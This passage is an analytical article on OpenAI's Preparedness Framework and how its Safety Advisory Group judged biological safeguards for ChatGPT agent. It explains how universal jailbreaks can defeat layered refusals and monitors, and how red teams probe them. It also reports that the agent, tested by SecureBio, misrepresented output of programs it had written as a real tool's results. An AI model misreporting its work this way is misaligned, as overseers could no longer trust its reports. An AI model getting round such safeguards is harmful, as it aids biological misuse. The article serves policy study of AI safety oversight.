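# How OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group Judged Safeguards for Models Treated as High in Biology

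## How OpenAI's 2025 framework decides whether safeguards are sufficient

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, has a written policy for recognizing when an AI model could help someone cause mass harm, and for deciding whether the protections around such a model are good enough to release it. The policy is the Preparedness Framework. A first version came out in December 2023. The second, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dates from 15 April 2025, and OpenAI was working under it when it first began to treat its models as having "High" capability in biology. (The company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).)

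At least 12 AI companies had published or announced policies of this kind by November 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update to an international expert review of AI risks. Many of their provisions follow what the next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), calls an "if-then commitment", which requires the developer to put certain protections in place if tests show that a model can do a certain dangerous thing. Capability tests do much to establish whether a model meets the condition, but it is harder to judge whether the protections work well enough. At OpenAI, an internal committee of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) assesses the protections and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides.

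### Why biology, and what counts as High

Under the framework, OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means the ability to speed up AI research. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, a post from June 2025, explains why biology is included. A model that can reason over biological data and guide laboratory experiments is useful for discovering drugs, but it could also help people with little expertise recreate a known biological threat, or help skilled people build a weapon. An attacker would still need a laboratory and sensitive materials, which OpenAI considers real obstacles, though "not absolute" ones. OpenAI also rejects waiting for a biological attack before deciding how strong safeguards should be.

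A capability becomes a tracked category only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. A plausible causal path must lead from the model to the harm, tests must be able to measure the capability, and the harm must be severe. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of about 2021. Finally, people must feel the harm immediately, or have no feasible way to avert it once the process has begun.

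OpenAI defines severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company set the threshold this high so that the gravest risks would get attention in proportion to their size. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet Californian and European law, covers risks of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property losses, from a single incident. When OpenAI (2026) announced that document in May 2026, it added that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI also has measures against smaller harms, but a finding that safeguards are sufficient under the Preparedness Framework covers only severe harms.

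The framework has two capability levels. A model is High in the biological and chemical category if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. Counterfactual assistance is help beyond what the person could have had with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A novice is "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", so the definition concerns people with some training but no special skill in weapons. OpenAI fears that a High model would make familiar types of terrorist attack by non-state groups more likely and more frequent.

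A model is Critical in biology if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can be connected to equipment and complete the whole production cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. Critical capability requires safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI had not yet specified what safeguards would be adequate at that level, so version 2 commits the company to halt further development until it has. OpenAI first applied the Critical label in September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, for cybersecurity.

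Under its definition of High, OpenAI gives priority to biological tests over chemical ones, since biological threats are potentially more severe, and uses the biological results as the indicator for the whole category. The definition doesn't specify what share of novices a model must enable. Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, that it could refer to a model that enables 0.01% of novices or one that enables all of them. The text gives no way to choose between these readings, so whoever applies the definition has to decide.

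### From test scores to a capability finding

The framework automatically covers every frontier model (a model at the leading edge of capability) that OpenAI plans to release for outside use. It also covers agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they advance the frontier substantially. An existing model is covered again if its conditions of use change so much that the old reports no longer fit, for instance because OpenAI wants to publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. SAG decides unclear cases.

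OpenAI first runs the model through automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations. As of April 2025, the biological tests measured how useful the model's information would be to a person making a weapon, across five stages from the first idea to release. They also measured how well the model could work directly with relevant tools. For each test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that suggests the model may have reached the capability level in question.

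A model that refuses to answer dangerous questions will score badly on a capability test even if it could answer them. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, known in the field as a helpful-only model. It also uses the strongest available settings and the best available scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. OpenAI does this to approximate what a determined adversary could get out of the model.

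OpenAI regards any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model can do, because people keep finding ways to get better performance from models after release. Stein-Perlman objected that testing is meant to establish what a model cannot do, which a lower bound does not show. A safety buffer, meaning a conservative allowance for better techniques to come, would fix this, but version 2 does not mention one. OpenAI's later practice partly addresses the objection. The *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to "appropriate safety margins" and gives the example of OpenAI treating models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. This is why OpenAI often writes of "treating" a model as High, which is a weaker claim than saying that the model is High.

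OpenAI compiles the scores, with anything that affects how to interpret them, into a Capabilities Report for SAG. SAG may find that the model has crossed the capability threshold and recommend that the company implement and test the matching safeguards. If the scores stayed under their indicative thresholds, SAG may find that the model has not crossed the capability threshold and recommend nothing further. It may also decide that it needs more evidence and ask for a "deep dive", which involves slower and more expensive work such as probing by human experts, laboratory studies or assessment by outside evaluators. For example, a study may test whether novices with a model's help succeed at harmless laboratory tasks that stand in for dangerous ones.

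OpenAI describes the capability finding as a "holistic judgment" based on all the available evidence, including how sound the tests are, and no score settles it automatically. In its June 2025 post, OpenAI conceded that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how a person would make a biological weapon, and that the assessments cannot definitively predict misuse.

### Choosing the safeguards and writing them up

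OpenAI works on safeguards once SAG finds that a model has reached High, and may start earlier if it expects the model to get there. It first lists the plausible ways the planned deployment could lead to the severe harm. For each one, it picks safeguards that already exist or that it should build. It then chooses a way to measure how well each safeguard works and an "efficacy threshold", the level the safeguard has to reach.

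High capability in biology triggers two sets of requirements. Security controls must protect the model from theft, because a thief with the weights can remove the refusals and run the model where OpenAI can't monitor it. Safeguards against misuse by malicious users must be in place before outsiders can use the model. Version 2 also describes safeguards against a misaligned model, one that causes harm of its own accord, but does not list them among the requirements for High biological capability.

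The results go into a Safeguards Report, the main document on which SAG judges sufficiency. It should contain:

- the identified ways in which severe harm could come about in this deployment, each matched to the safeguards and security controls that address it;
- details of how effective those safeguards are;
- an assessment of the residual risk, the risk of severe harm that remains with the safeguards in place;
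- any notable limitations of the information.

The report is in effect an argument supported by evidence. Aviation and nuclear power use a more demanding form of this, the safety case, which OpenAI defines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) as a comprehensive, structured and evidence-based argument about risk. In that paper, which is about training frontier models, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI models as they are in those industries. Version 2 does not hold a Safeguards Report to the standard of a safety case.

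Under the framework, OpenAI expects to reuse safeguards from one deployment to the next, so most deployments may need few new safeguards and little testing beyond what earlier models have already had. This saves effort, but it also means that a finding about one model can strongly influence judgments about later ones. Whether it should depends on how similar the models, users and products are.

Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports are internal documents. Outsiders normally see a system card instead, which OpenAI publishes with a model to summarize its tests and safeguards. One example is the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (17 July 2025).

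### Three claims about malicious users

OpenAI sets out three claims that could be used to show that a bad actor cannot use a High model to cause mass casualties, and it suggests tests for each. The claims and tests refer to jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get round its safeguards, and to red teaming, in which people or automated systems deliberately attack the safeguards to find out where they fail.

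| Claim | What OpenAI has to show | Tests it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Users cannot draw out the dangerous capability, for instance because the model refuses and withstands jailbreaks | Automated and expert red teaming, scored by success for the resources spent; how common jailbreaks were in past deployments; results of public jailbreak bounties and of jailbreak benchmarks |
| Usage monitoring | If the model does help, automated systems and human reviewers stop or catch the user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale | Red teaming of each detection and review mechanism; response-time targets for human monitoring teams, and their past performance; time taken to fix a newly known jailbreak; red teamers' success at creating accounts without detection |
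| Trust-based access | The people who get the model will not use it in a way that risks severe harm | Release to gradually wider groups of users, with careful monitoring for abuse |

These claims are examples, and OpenAI warns readers not to treat them as a checklist for any given launch. The company must establish that at least one claim sufficiently addresses each plausible known route to severe harm. A model that refuses badly may therefore still pass if the monitoring is good enough, and a model that rarely refuses may pass if only trustworthy people can access it.

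Red teams for biology are hard to staff. OpenAI explained in its June 2025 post that most experts in breaking AI safeguards do not know enough biology to tell whether an answer is dangerous, while most biologists have little experience of breaking safeguards. OpenAI said that it uses both groups for different parts of the testing and pairs them for the most sophisticated attacks. A low attack success rate would be weak evidence of robustness if the red team had only one of the two skills.

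A universal jailbreak is a single reusable way of prompting that defeats a model's safeguards across many harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has searched for such jailbreaks in OpenAI's biological safeguards. OpenAI has described the unusual access it gave the institute for this work: non-public prototypes of the safeguard systems, helpful-only variants of models, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that act as safety monitors. OpenAI also switched off some protections during testing so that the institute could probe the others separately.

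Some invented figures show why a universal jailbreak matters so much. If a model refuses 95 of every 100 dangerous requests, and a monitor blocks 90 of every 100 dangerous answers that get past the refusals, the user receives a dangerous answer to 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, of dangerous requests, which is one in 200. This holds only if the requests are drawn at random and the two layers fail independently. An attacker with a universal jailbreak does not send random requests. The refusal rate against that person may be close to zero, which leaves the monitor to block the answers, and it lets through one in ten. If the same technique also gets past the monitor, the only remaining safeguard is later human review. Because the framework is about the worst attacker, a low average failure rate is weak evidence that the safeguards are sufficient.

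OpenAI suggests measuring how well monitors detect misuse by their precision and recall. Recall is the share of harmful exchanges that a monitor flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are actually harmful. Recall matters more for rare and catastrophic misuse, but precision cannot fall too far, because human reviewers have to work through the flags quickly enough to be useful.

Some of the suggested tests are weaker than others. Stein-Perlman thought the claims about safeguards against malicious users were a valid way to argue for safety, but doubted one of the robustness tests, the prevalence of jailbreaks in past deployments. A low count is weak evidence that a new model would withstand repeated attacks by a sophisticated team, and it is nearly irrelevant where misuse by even one team is unacceptable. For trust-based access, OpenAI lists several possible safeguards, including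 identity checks, existing customer relationships and rules for particular classes of user, but the only test it suggests is to widen access step by step and watch for abuse. That test can reveal a bad choice of user only after the user has the model.

### How SAG weighs the case

SAG uses both reports to decide whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI says the group will base this decision on four factors. The first is how capable the model is, according to the Capabilities Report. The second is the risks that the threat model links to that capability, with advice from internal or outside experts where needed. The third is the safeguards and how effective they are, according to the Safeguards Report. The fourth is the baseline risk from other deployments, which SAG assesses by looking at other developers' models that have crossed the same thresholds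 and any public evidence of the safeguards on them.

SAG then has three options. If it is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, it can recommend deployment. If it is unsure, it can ask for further evaluation of how well they work. If it finds them insufficient, it can recommend other deployment conditions, or additional or more effective safeguards, that would sufficiently reduce the risk. SAG tries to keep these recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating the risk. Judging from the June 2025 post, they could include a later release, a narrower group of users, or a product with certain features turned off.

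If OpenAI finds safeguards sufficient but later gets reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected, it has committed to checking that evidence and reviewing whether the safeguards are still sufficient.

The baseline risk needs more explanation, because it brings other companies' conduct into a judgment about OpenAI's own product. The reasoning is counterfactual. If a rival's unprotected model already gives novices the same help, a strict safeguard on OpenAI's model prevents less harm than it otherwise would, since an attacker can go elsewhere. Version 2 has a separate clause on "marginal risk" for the strongest form of this situation, in which another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the level of safeguards that it requires of itself. It must first rigorously confirm that the other release has taken place, and it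 may make the change only if

- it assesses that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
- it keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back that up.

Stein-Perlman, generally a harsh critic of OpenAI, thought this clause good on the whole, mainly for the promises to announce a change and share evidence, but did not trust the company to stay more protective than the rival. SAG considers the baseline risk every time it judges sufficiency, but OpenAI must publicly acknowledge only an adjustment of the required level. Version 2 does not specify how much the baseline may count in an ordinary finding before it amounts to an adjustment. OpenAI could therefore find a safeguard sufficient partly because of other companies' models without having to say so in the system card.

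### A standard without a number

The procedure depends on whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk, but OpenAI attaches no figure to that phrase. Version 2 contains no maximum probability of a severe attack, no acceptable number of successful jailbreaks and no required hours of red teaming. The efficacy thresholds for individual safeguards may well be numerical, but the document does not state them or give a rule for combining them into an acceptable level of residual risk. SAG must instead find "that it is confident" the safeguards meet the standard. In its June 2025 post, OpenAI describes the same test in everyday language and promises to hold back a High model "until we're confident the risks have been sufficiently mitigated".

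Stein-Perlman's central criticism was that, although the directions OpenAI proposed against misuse were fine, it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". Any dangerous model, at any level of capability, would need its risk sufficiently minimized, so that requirement alone does not distinguish adequate safeguards from inadequate ones.

OpenAI has some reason not to set a numerical limit. Nobody has a record of AI-assisted biological attacks from which to calculate a failure rate, and OpenAI notes in version 2 that safeguards may have to reduce the risk of harms "that have never been realized". No test now available could show whether a model met a precise limit, such as one chance in a million per year. OpenAI's approach is also not unusual. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that risk thresholds across the industry are often implicit, meaning that they can be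 inferred from a developer's actions, such as restricting access or delaying a release, but do not rest on measurable evidence of harm. The *Frontier Governance Framework* of 2026 adds that OpenAI considers the scale and probability of harm when it assesses residual risk, but it also gives no figure.

An OpenAI official has made the standard sound stricter than the framework does. "We basically need, like, near perfection," the official told Axios for *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), adding that human monitoring and enforcement must quickly catch whatever automated detection misses. The framework does not use that wording, and SAG could find safeguards sufficient even if they fall well short of near perfection.

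The difficulty of measuring seems a fair reason for leaving out a number, but a weaker one for leaving out everything else that would make the standard precise, such as the minimum red teaming a High model must withstand or the kind of finding that would block a release. Without these details, an outsider cannot show that a given SAG finding broke the rule, but can still judge whether SAG's evidence supports confidence and compare how SAG treated different models.

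### Who sits on SAG, and who decides

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2, describes the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) as "a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders". OpenAI Leadership, defined as the CEO or a person the CEO designates, appoints the members and the chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership may renew. The chair's role is also supposed to rotate.

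The SAG chair "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG". Version 2 sets no number of members, quorum or vote, so the chair decides the group's finding when members disagree. SAG may, but need not, seek independent expert opinions on the evidence, which it then includes in its review. OpenAI commits to documenting SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and SAG's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information.

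SAG sends its recommendation to leadership, which can approve or reject it and makes every final decision, including whether to deploy and whether to accept any residual risk. Leadership can also act without SAG, so the group cannot, in the framework's word, "filibuster" a release by withholding its view. For a High model, this is in some tension with the rule that the model "must have" sufficient safeguards before deployment. The rule binds the company, but the CEO or the CEO's delegate makes the final decision on whether the company has met it. Critics have made this point, including in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025).

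The board of directors oversees leadership through its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which has visibility into the process, can review decisions and can require reports from leadership. The board may reverse a decision or order a different course where necessary. Version 2 does not require the committee's approval for release, so a model can complete the whole procedure without a board decision. Under a fast track for emergencies, SAG takes up a report urgently and its chair coordinates an immediate response with leadership.

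### What version 2 changed

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) already included SAG, the one-year rotation, the chair's deciding role and the sentence about filibusters. Its standard for release was different and had a clearer threshold. It graded risk as low, medium, high or critical, both before safeguards ("pre-mitigation") and after ("post-mitigation"), and OpenAI could deploy a model only if its post-mitigation score was medium or below.

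OpenAI had planned to measure the score after safeguards by running the same capability tests again on the protected model. A model trained to refuse will fail those tests if the tester simply asks the questions, so it will look safe even though a user with a jailbreak can still get the answers. OpenAI called this approach "flawed" in the change log of version 2 and replaced it with an assessment of each safeguard and its efficacy. The new method is better because it examines whether the protections hold up under attack, but OpenAI also gave up the medium threshold and replaced it with the phrase "sufficiently minimize."

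OpenAI also changed the biological thresholds. The 2023 document rated a model Critical if it enabled anyone, even someone with no training, to create a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. Version 2 omits that clause. It lists known threats under High, and its wording for Critical covers novel threats and full automation. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological risks from the tracked categories to a list of research topics.

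Outside checks became more conditional. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluations and safeguards. Under version 2, it works with outside testers when it judges that a deployment warrants it and when good testing is available. Stein-Perlman called this change "weaker but more honest", arguing that the company had ignored the earlier promise. Version 2 also prioritizes continuous red teaming over the yearly safety drills of 2023. It omits two smaller provisions involving the board. Under the 2023 text, leadership appointed SAG's members in consultation with the directors, and the directors were entitled to documentation without asking for it.

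OpenAI had no High model in biology to apply the new standard to until the summer of 2025. On 18 June, it still placed o3, one of its reasoning models, below the High threshold, but warned that it expected upcoming models to reach that level. It released ChatGPT agent a month later.

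## ChatGPT agent: why a borderline model was treated as High

ChatGPT agent is a version of ChatGPT that carries out long tasks on a virtual computer. It belongs to the same model family as o3, can run code, and combines two earlier OpenAI products: deep research, which searches many sources and writes reports, and Operator, which works through websites in a browser. OpenAI released it on 17 July 2025, and it was the first model the company treated as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI said in the system card that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. SAG recommended the High label anyway, and OpenAI adopted it as a precaution.

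### The finding on o3 and the warning in June

SAG first applied version 2 of the framework in April 2025, to o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini. It determined that neither reached High in any tracked category, so OpenAI did not have to produce a Safeguards Report for them. According to the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but OpenAI considered this risk limited because such experts already know the field well. OpenAI also repeated a warning it had given with deep research, that several tests showed its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. It expected them to cross that line "in the near future".

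OpenAI made this forecast more prominent in its June announcement. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told Axios that the company expected "some of the successors of our o3" to reach High, but OpenAI gave no date. Heidecke was more worried about people copying threats that experts already understand than about entirely new ones. OpenAI said that its board's Safety and Security Committee had already reviewed its approach, and that early versions of the planned safeguards were running on o3 and other models. The company therefore had some protections to build on when it applied the High label in July.

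OpenAI's rival Anthropic had already acted in this way in May. When it released Claude 4, it activated extra precautions because of the risk that the model would help spread biological and nuclear threats.

### How the agent scored

OpenAI gave the agent four sets of biology questions it had also used for o3. One set requires long written answers about the five stages of making a biological weapon. An older OpenAI model grades these answers against rubrics designed with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents. Another set has 350 unpublished questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong, from the biosecurity organization SecureBio.

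The third set adapts ProtocolQA, a public collection of multiple-choice questions about laboratory procedures. OpenAI removed the answer options from 108 of them, which makes the test harder and closer to real work. Each question gives a common procedure with a serious error and describes the result in the laboratory, and the test taker has to explain how to fix the procedure. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience took the test for comparison.

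The last set covers tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing the work or asking someone who has. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific wrote these multiple-choice questions and never published them, so a model with a browser cannot look up the answers.

| Test | Human baseline | o3, as reported in April 2025 | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | None given | Above 20% at every stage | Above 20% at every stage |
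| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | Above the baseline | Above the baseline, but no higher than earlier models |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 42% (median expert), 54% (expert consensus) | 43% with browsing | Best of the models compared, but below 42% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63% (80th-percentile PhD expert), 80% (expert consensus) | Between the two baselines | Between the two baselines |

The two models' scores barely differ. On ProtocolQA, the agent scored below the 43% that OpenAI had reported for o3 in April, when SAG found that o3 was not High. OpenAI had since done more to remove contamination, meaning cases in which a model could find an answer online instead of working it out, and this lowered o3's score. After this correction, the agent scored higher than o3, but every model scored below the median expert.

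The virology questions help even less in locating the threshold. GPT-4o, a much weaker model than o3, already beat the human average on them, so beating that average cannot be enough to make a model High. The tacit-knowledge result is more impressive because most of the PhD experts scored below 63%, but o3 had passed that mark too. OpenAI's system card gives no indicative threshold for any of the four tests, so readers can't tell whether the agent crossed one that o3 had not, or whether SAG reached a different conclusion from much the same scores.

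### Where the agent did better than o3

The best evidence of a real advance came from SecureBio. Eight of its staff tested a helpful-only version of the agent and found it roughly equal to o3 on tasks that gain little from searching and comparing sources. It did better than o3 on tasks where searching helps, and SecureBio thought this gave it some "qualitatively new capabilities" that would be particularly useful to a malicious person.

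SecureBio based this view partly on questions chosen to reveal any difference between the agent and o3. It picked hard questions that o3 got right in at most three of ten attempts, and control questions that o3 always answered correctly. The Virology Capabilities Test, a difficult benchmark of laboratory troubleshooting, supplied 15 hard and ten control questions. The agent answered the controls and failed the hard ones, just as o3 did.

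The result was different on World-Class Biology, a set of questions that SecureBio built to measure expertise that few scientists have. SecureBio selected ten that depend mainly on a thorough literature search and that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. An agent no better than o3, with a 15% chance of answering each question correctly, would get four or more right about one time in 20. The difference is probably real, but it is based on very few answers, and choosing questions that o3 tends to miss favors any model compared with it.

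Other results were mixed. The agent designed DNA fragments for a common laboratory technique almost perfectly. It partly succeeded in a simulated attempt to acquire a pathogen, getting past an error that had often stopped earlier models. But when it could not install a biological design tool, it wrote substitute programs and misrepresented their output as the tool's results. The product also appeared to change during some of the testing. After that, the agent answered following a single short step of reasoning, usually about 15 seconds, and scored below o3 on two further question sets. Those low scores more likely reflect the disruption to testing than a weak model.

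Two virologists at SecureBio also spent about ten hours probing the agent by hand. They found that its citations were more accurate than those of earlier models, which made obscure publications easier to find. It could handle several parts of a complex request in one interaction, from background knowledge to practical help. These abilities could plausibly add risk even if the agent has no more biological knowledge than o3, because a novice may struggle to find and combine the right sources. None of SecureBio's tests measured whether a novice could then do the work in a laboratory.

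### What the seven experts thought of novices

OpenAI came closer to answering that question in its expert deep dives. It invited seven people with backgrounds in biosafety and biosecurity to use a helpful-only version of the agent for three to five hours each. They tried potentially dangerous biological tasks, scored the results, compared the agent with other models and resources, and judged how much it would help people at various skill levels.

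The experts rated the agent, on average, as equivalent to a specialist in knowledge and troubleshooting. It did worse when it had to operate tools, perhaps because of incomplete answers and technical glitches. Overall, they rated its success at about 7.7 on a scale from one to ten. They thought it could compress days of research into minutes, and saw the greatest benefit for graduate students and for researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience and judgment.

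The experts were less sure about novices. They thought an undergraduate with some biology would still need practical skills and critical judgment. The agent gave some wrong details that could set back even a semi-experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars. But the experts also warned that "the real threat comes when a resourceful novice is willing to persist". Such an undergraduate fits the framework's definition of a novice fairly well, but a graduate student with years of lab experience is harder to classify. The experts' clearest finding that the agent helps therefore concerned people at or beyond the edge of the group the High threshold covers.

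This was also a survey of opinion after a few hours' use, with no control group. OpenAI did run a controlled study in which people without a biology background answered written questions with and without the agent, and it found no large effect. The participants used a version with safeguards, so the result is evidence about those safeguards and doesn't show how much an agent without them would help a novice.

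OpenAI separately asked specialists from Signature Science, a national security contractor, whether the model could help design new biological weapons, a capability relevant to the Critical level. They found that the model gave no significant help beyond existing resources, and they rated none of the conversations as Critical.

### Adding up small steps

OpenAI based the label on the trend across its models as well as on the agent's own results. Its earlier models were already on the cusp of High, and the agent was somewhat better. OpenAI argued that each recent gain "may appear minor" on its own, but that a series of such gains can take a model over the threshold. It therefore applied High safeguards before it had proof that the agent had crossed that threshold.

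The argument addresses a weakness in judging models one at a time. If SAG asks only whether each new model is much more dangerous than the last, and every step is small, the answer will always be no. OpenAI could then end up with a very dangerous model without noticing that any model had crossed the threshold. Comparing each model with a fixed threshold would avoid this, but the threshold for High is so loosely defined that it's hard to say what evidence would be definitive.

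The argument does not explain why OpenAI treated the agent as High but not earlier models. OpenAI had also said that its models were on the cusp when it released deep research and o3, and small gains had been adding up then too. SecureBio's results give some reason to start with the agent, and progress on safeguards may have made that easier, but OpenAI did not say which result was decisive.

The case for precaution is much stronger than the case that the agent had crossed the threshold. Let *p* be the probability that a model is High, *L* the harm that safeguards are expected to prevent if it is, and *C* the total downside of the safeguards, including the legitimate biology questions the model will refuse to answer. Safeguards are worth having if *pL* > *C*, or equivalently if *p* > *C/L*. Few people will attempt a biological attack, which lowers *L*, but a successful attack could kill thousands,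 so *p* can be well under one half and still justify the safeguards. Someone could therefore think the agent was probably not High and still agree with SAG's recommendation.

Nikki Teran, a biosecurity consultant at the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, praised the decision on these grounds. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran called a precautionary approach "essential" for emerging technologies and recommended it as a model for other developers.

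### A label is not a finding

Treating a model as High commits OpenAI to the same kind of safeguards as concluding that it is High, but tells outsiders less. If OpenAI had found that the agent crossed the threshold, outsiders could have used its scores as a reference point for later models and rival models. The precautionary label meant only that SAG could no longer rule out High capability with enough confidence.

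The difference could also matter when SAG judges the safeguards, because it considers the model's capability there too. If SAG believes a model might well be below High, it could accept a larger chance that the safeguards will fail, because a failure would do less damage. The precaution would have its full benefit only if SAG judged the safeguards as though the model were certainly High. OpenAI did not say which assumption SAG made for the agent.

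News coverage tended to miss the distinction. In the Fortune article *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid...*, Nolan (2025) wrote that the classification meant the model "can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. That matches the framework's definition of High, but OpenAI had not claimed that the agent could do this, as the same article later reported.

Version 2 of the framework does not clearly provide for treating a model as High without deciding whether it is. This option is not among the responses to a Capabilities Report that the framework lists for SAG, but the list is introduced with "these can include", so it isn't exhaustive. Other passages support caution. The framework treats test results as a lower bound, and in it OpenAI promises to start work early on safeguards for a model that "appears likely to cross" a threshold.

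That promise covers preparing safeguards and does not mention labeling a model High. Still, version 2 does not forbid OpenAI from applying stricter protections than it has to, and the practice fits the document's purpose. The lack of an explicit rule matters more for models that SAG chooses not to treat this way. Version 2 does not specify how much doubt should trigger precaution, so SAG could decline to take the same precaution with a similar model without breaking any explicit commitment. OpenAI put the practice in writing only in 2026, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

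### The public defense, and the problem of o3

Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, was one of two employees who publicly explained the decision when the agent came out. Barak wrote that in 2024 models may have offered only what a search engine would find, but that this was no longer true and "the risk is very real". Barak could not say for sure that the agent would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive safeguards.

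Barak, whom Nolan also quoted, worried about biology in particular because materials are less of an obstacle to making a biological weapon than a nuclear one, so safety depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill. An agent without safeguards could make knowledge less scarce by giving advice closer to a specialist's. The seven experts' ratings support this claim about knowledge, but the experts also thought inexperienced users would still lack the practical skill, which Barak did not claim the agent would supply.

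Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, likewise said that the company had activated the safeguards without definitive evidence. Gu described High as a label for a model that could significantly lower the barriers to biological misuse before any safety controls are applied, "even if risk isn't certain". This test is looser than the framework's, which requires that a High model "can" give novices meaningful help, but it more accurately describes what SAG did with the agent.

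Zach Stein-Perlman, the critic of the framework, thought OpenAI was right about the agent but questioned its judgment of o3. In *ChatGPT Agent: evals and safeguards* (2025), he concluded that the agent performed much like o3 on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities. It seemed to him that the agent might be High, but then o3 might be too, and OpenAI had "never explained" why it believed that o3 gave novices no meaningful help.

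Before the agent existed, Stein-Perlman had already objected in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (2025) that OpenAI did not say how it got from o3's scores to the conclusion that the model was on the cusp, or what result would have changed its mind. The model had matched or beaten experts on several of the tests, which, if anything, suggested dangerous capability.

Outside results for o3 strengthen the objection. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8% on the full Virology Capabilities Test, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. In direct comparisons, o3 outperformed 94% of them. These results do not prove that a novice could use o3's advice, but they make it hard to be confident that the model was safely below the threshold.

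The similarity could also mean that neither model was High. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* gives some support for treating them differently. It cites the World-Class Biology and pathogen acquisition results as signs of greater risk, though it notes that the agent was otherwise close to o3. On the published evidence, the increase in capability seems too small to explain the whole change from "not High" to "treated as High". A better explanation is that SAG changed how it handled uncertainty, since it classed a borderline model as not High in April but treated one as High in July. The July approach is more defensible, and it makes the April finding look too generous.

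### Later evidence on novices

For months, it was unclear whether models of this generation could make novices capable in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomized trial published in February 2026, tested this by giving some novices access to AI models from mid-2025 and others only the internet. The main measure was whether they completed a core sequence of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

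This is evidence against a large effect, but not strong evidence, because few people in either group succeeded. The 95% confidence interval puts the success rate with AI between about a quarter of the rate without it and 2.6 times that rate. The group with AI also had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. Among participants who stayed for the full study, 80% of those with AI succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of those without it. That difference was statistically significant, but the difference in the full sample was not.

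The same month, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) said in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that they ran their study because it "remains unclear" whether models with strong biology scores help novices do better than the internet alone. If OpenAI had held off on High safeguards until there was a laboratory trial, it would have had to wait until seven months after the agent's launch. In that time it released GPT-5, whose reasoning version it also treated as High, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*. The trial was also too small to settle whether the agent had crossed the threshold.

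## ChatGPT agent: the safeguards and the finding that they were sufficient

Once SAG had recommended treating ChatGPT agent as High, OpenAI could release it only with safeguards that sufficiently minimized the risk of severe biological harm. SAG found that the planned safeguards met this standard. OpenAI summarized the Safeguards Report behind this finding in the agent's system card, leaving out details that might help attackers. Basing the case for release on safeguards was new for OpenAI. In its April 2025 framework, the company had written that its models' "own limitations" had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy, but it could no longer rely on those limitations for the agent.

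### The threat model

OpenAI began by working out who might misuse the agent and how. With outside specialists in biosecurity, virology and computational biology, it described types of attacker by their motives, resources and abilities. It focused on scenarios that were plausible with current science, gave AI a central role and led to significant harm.

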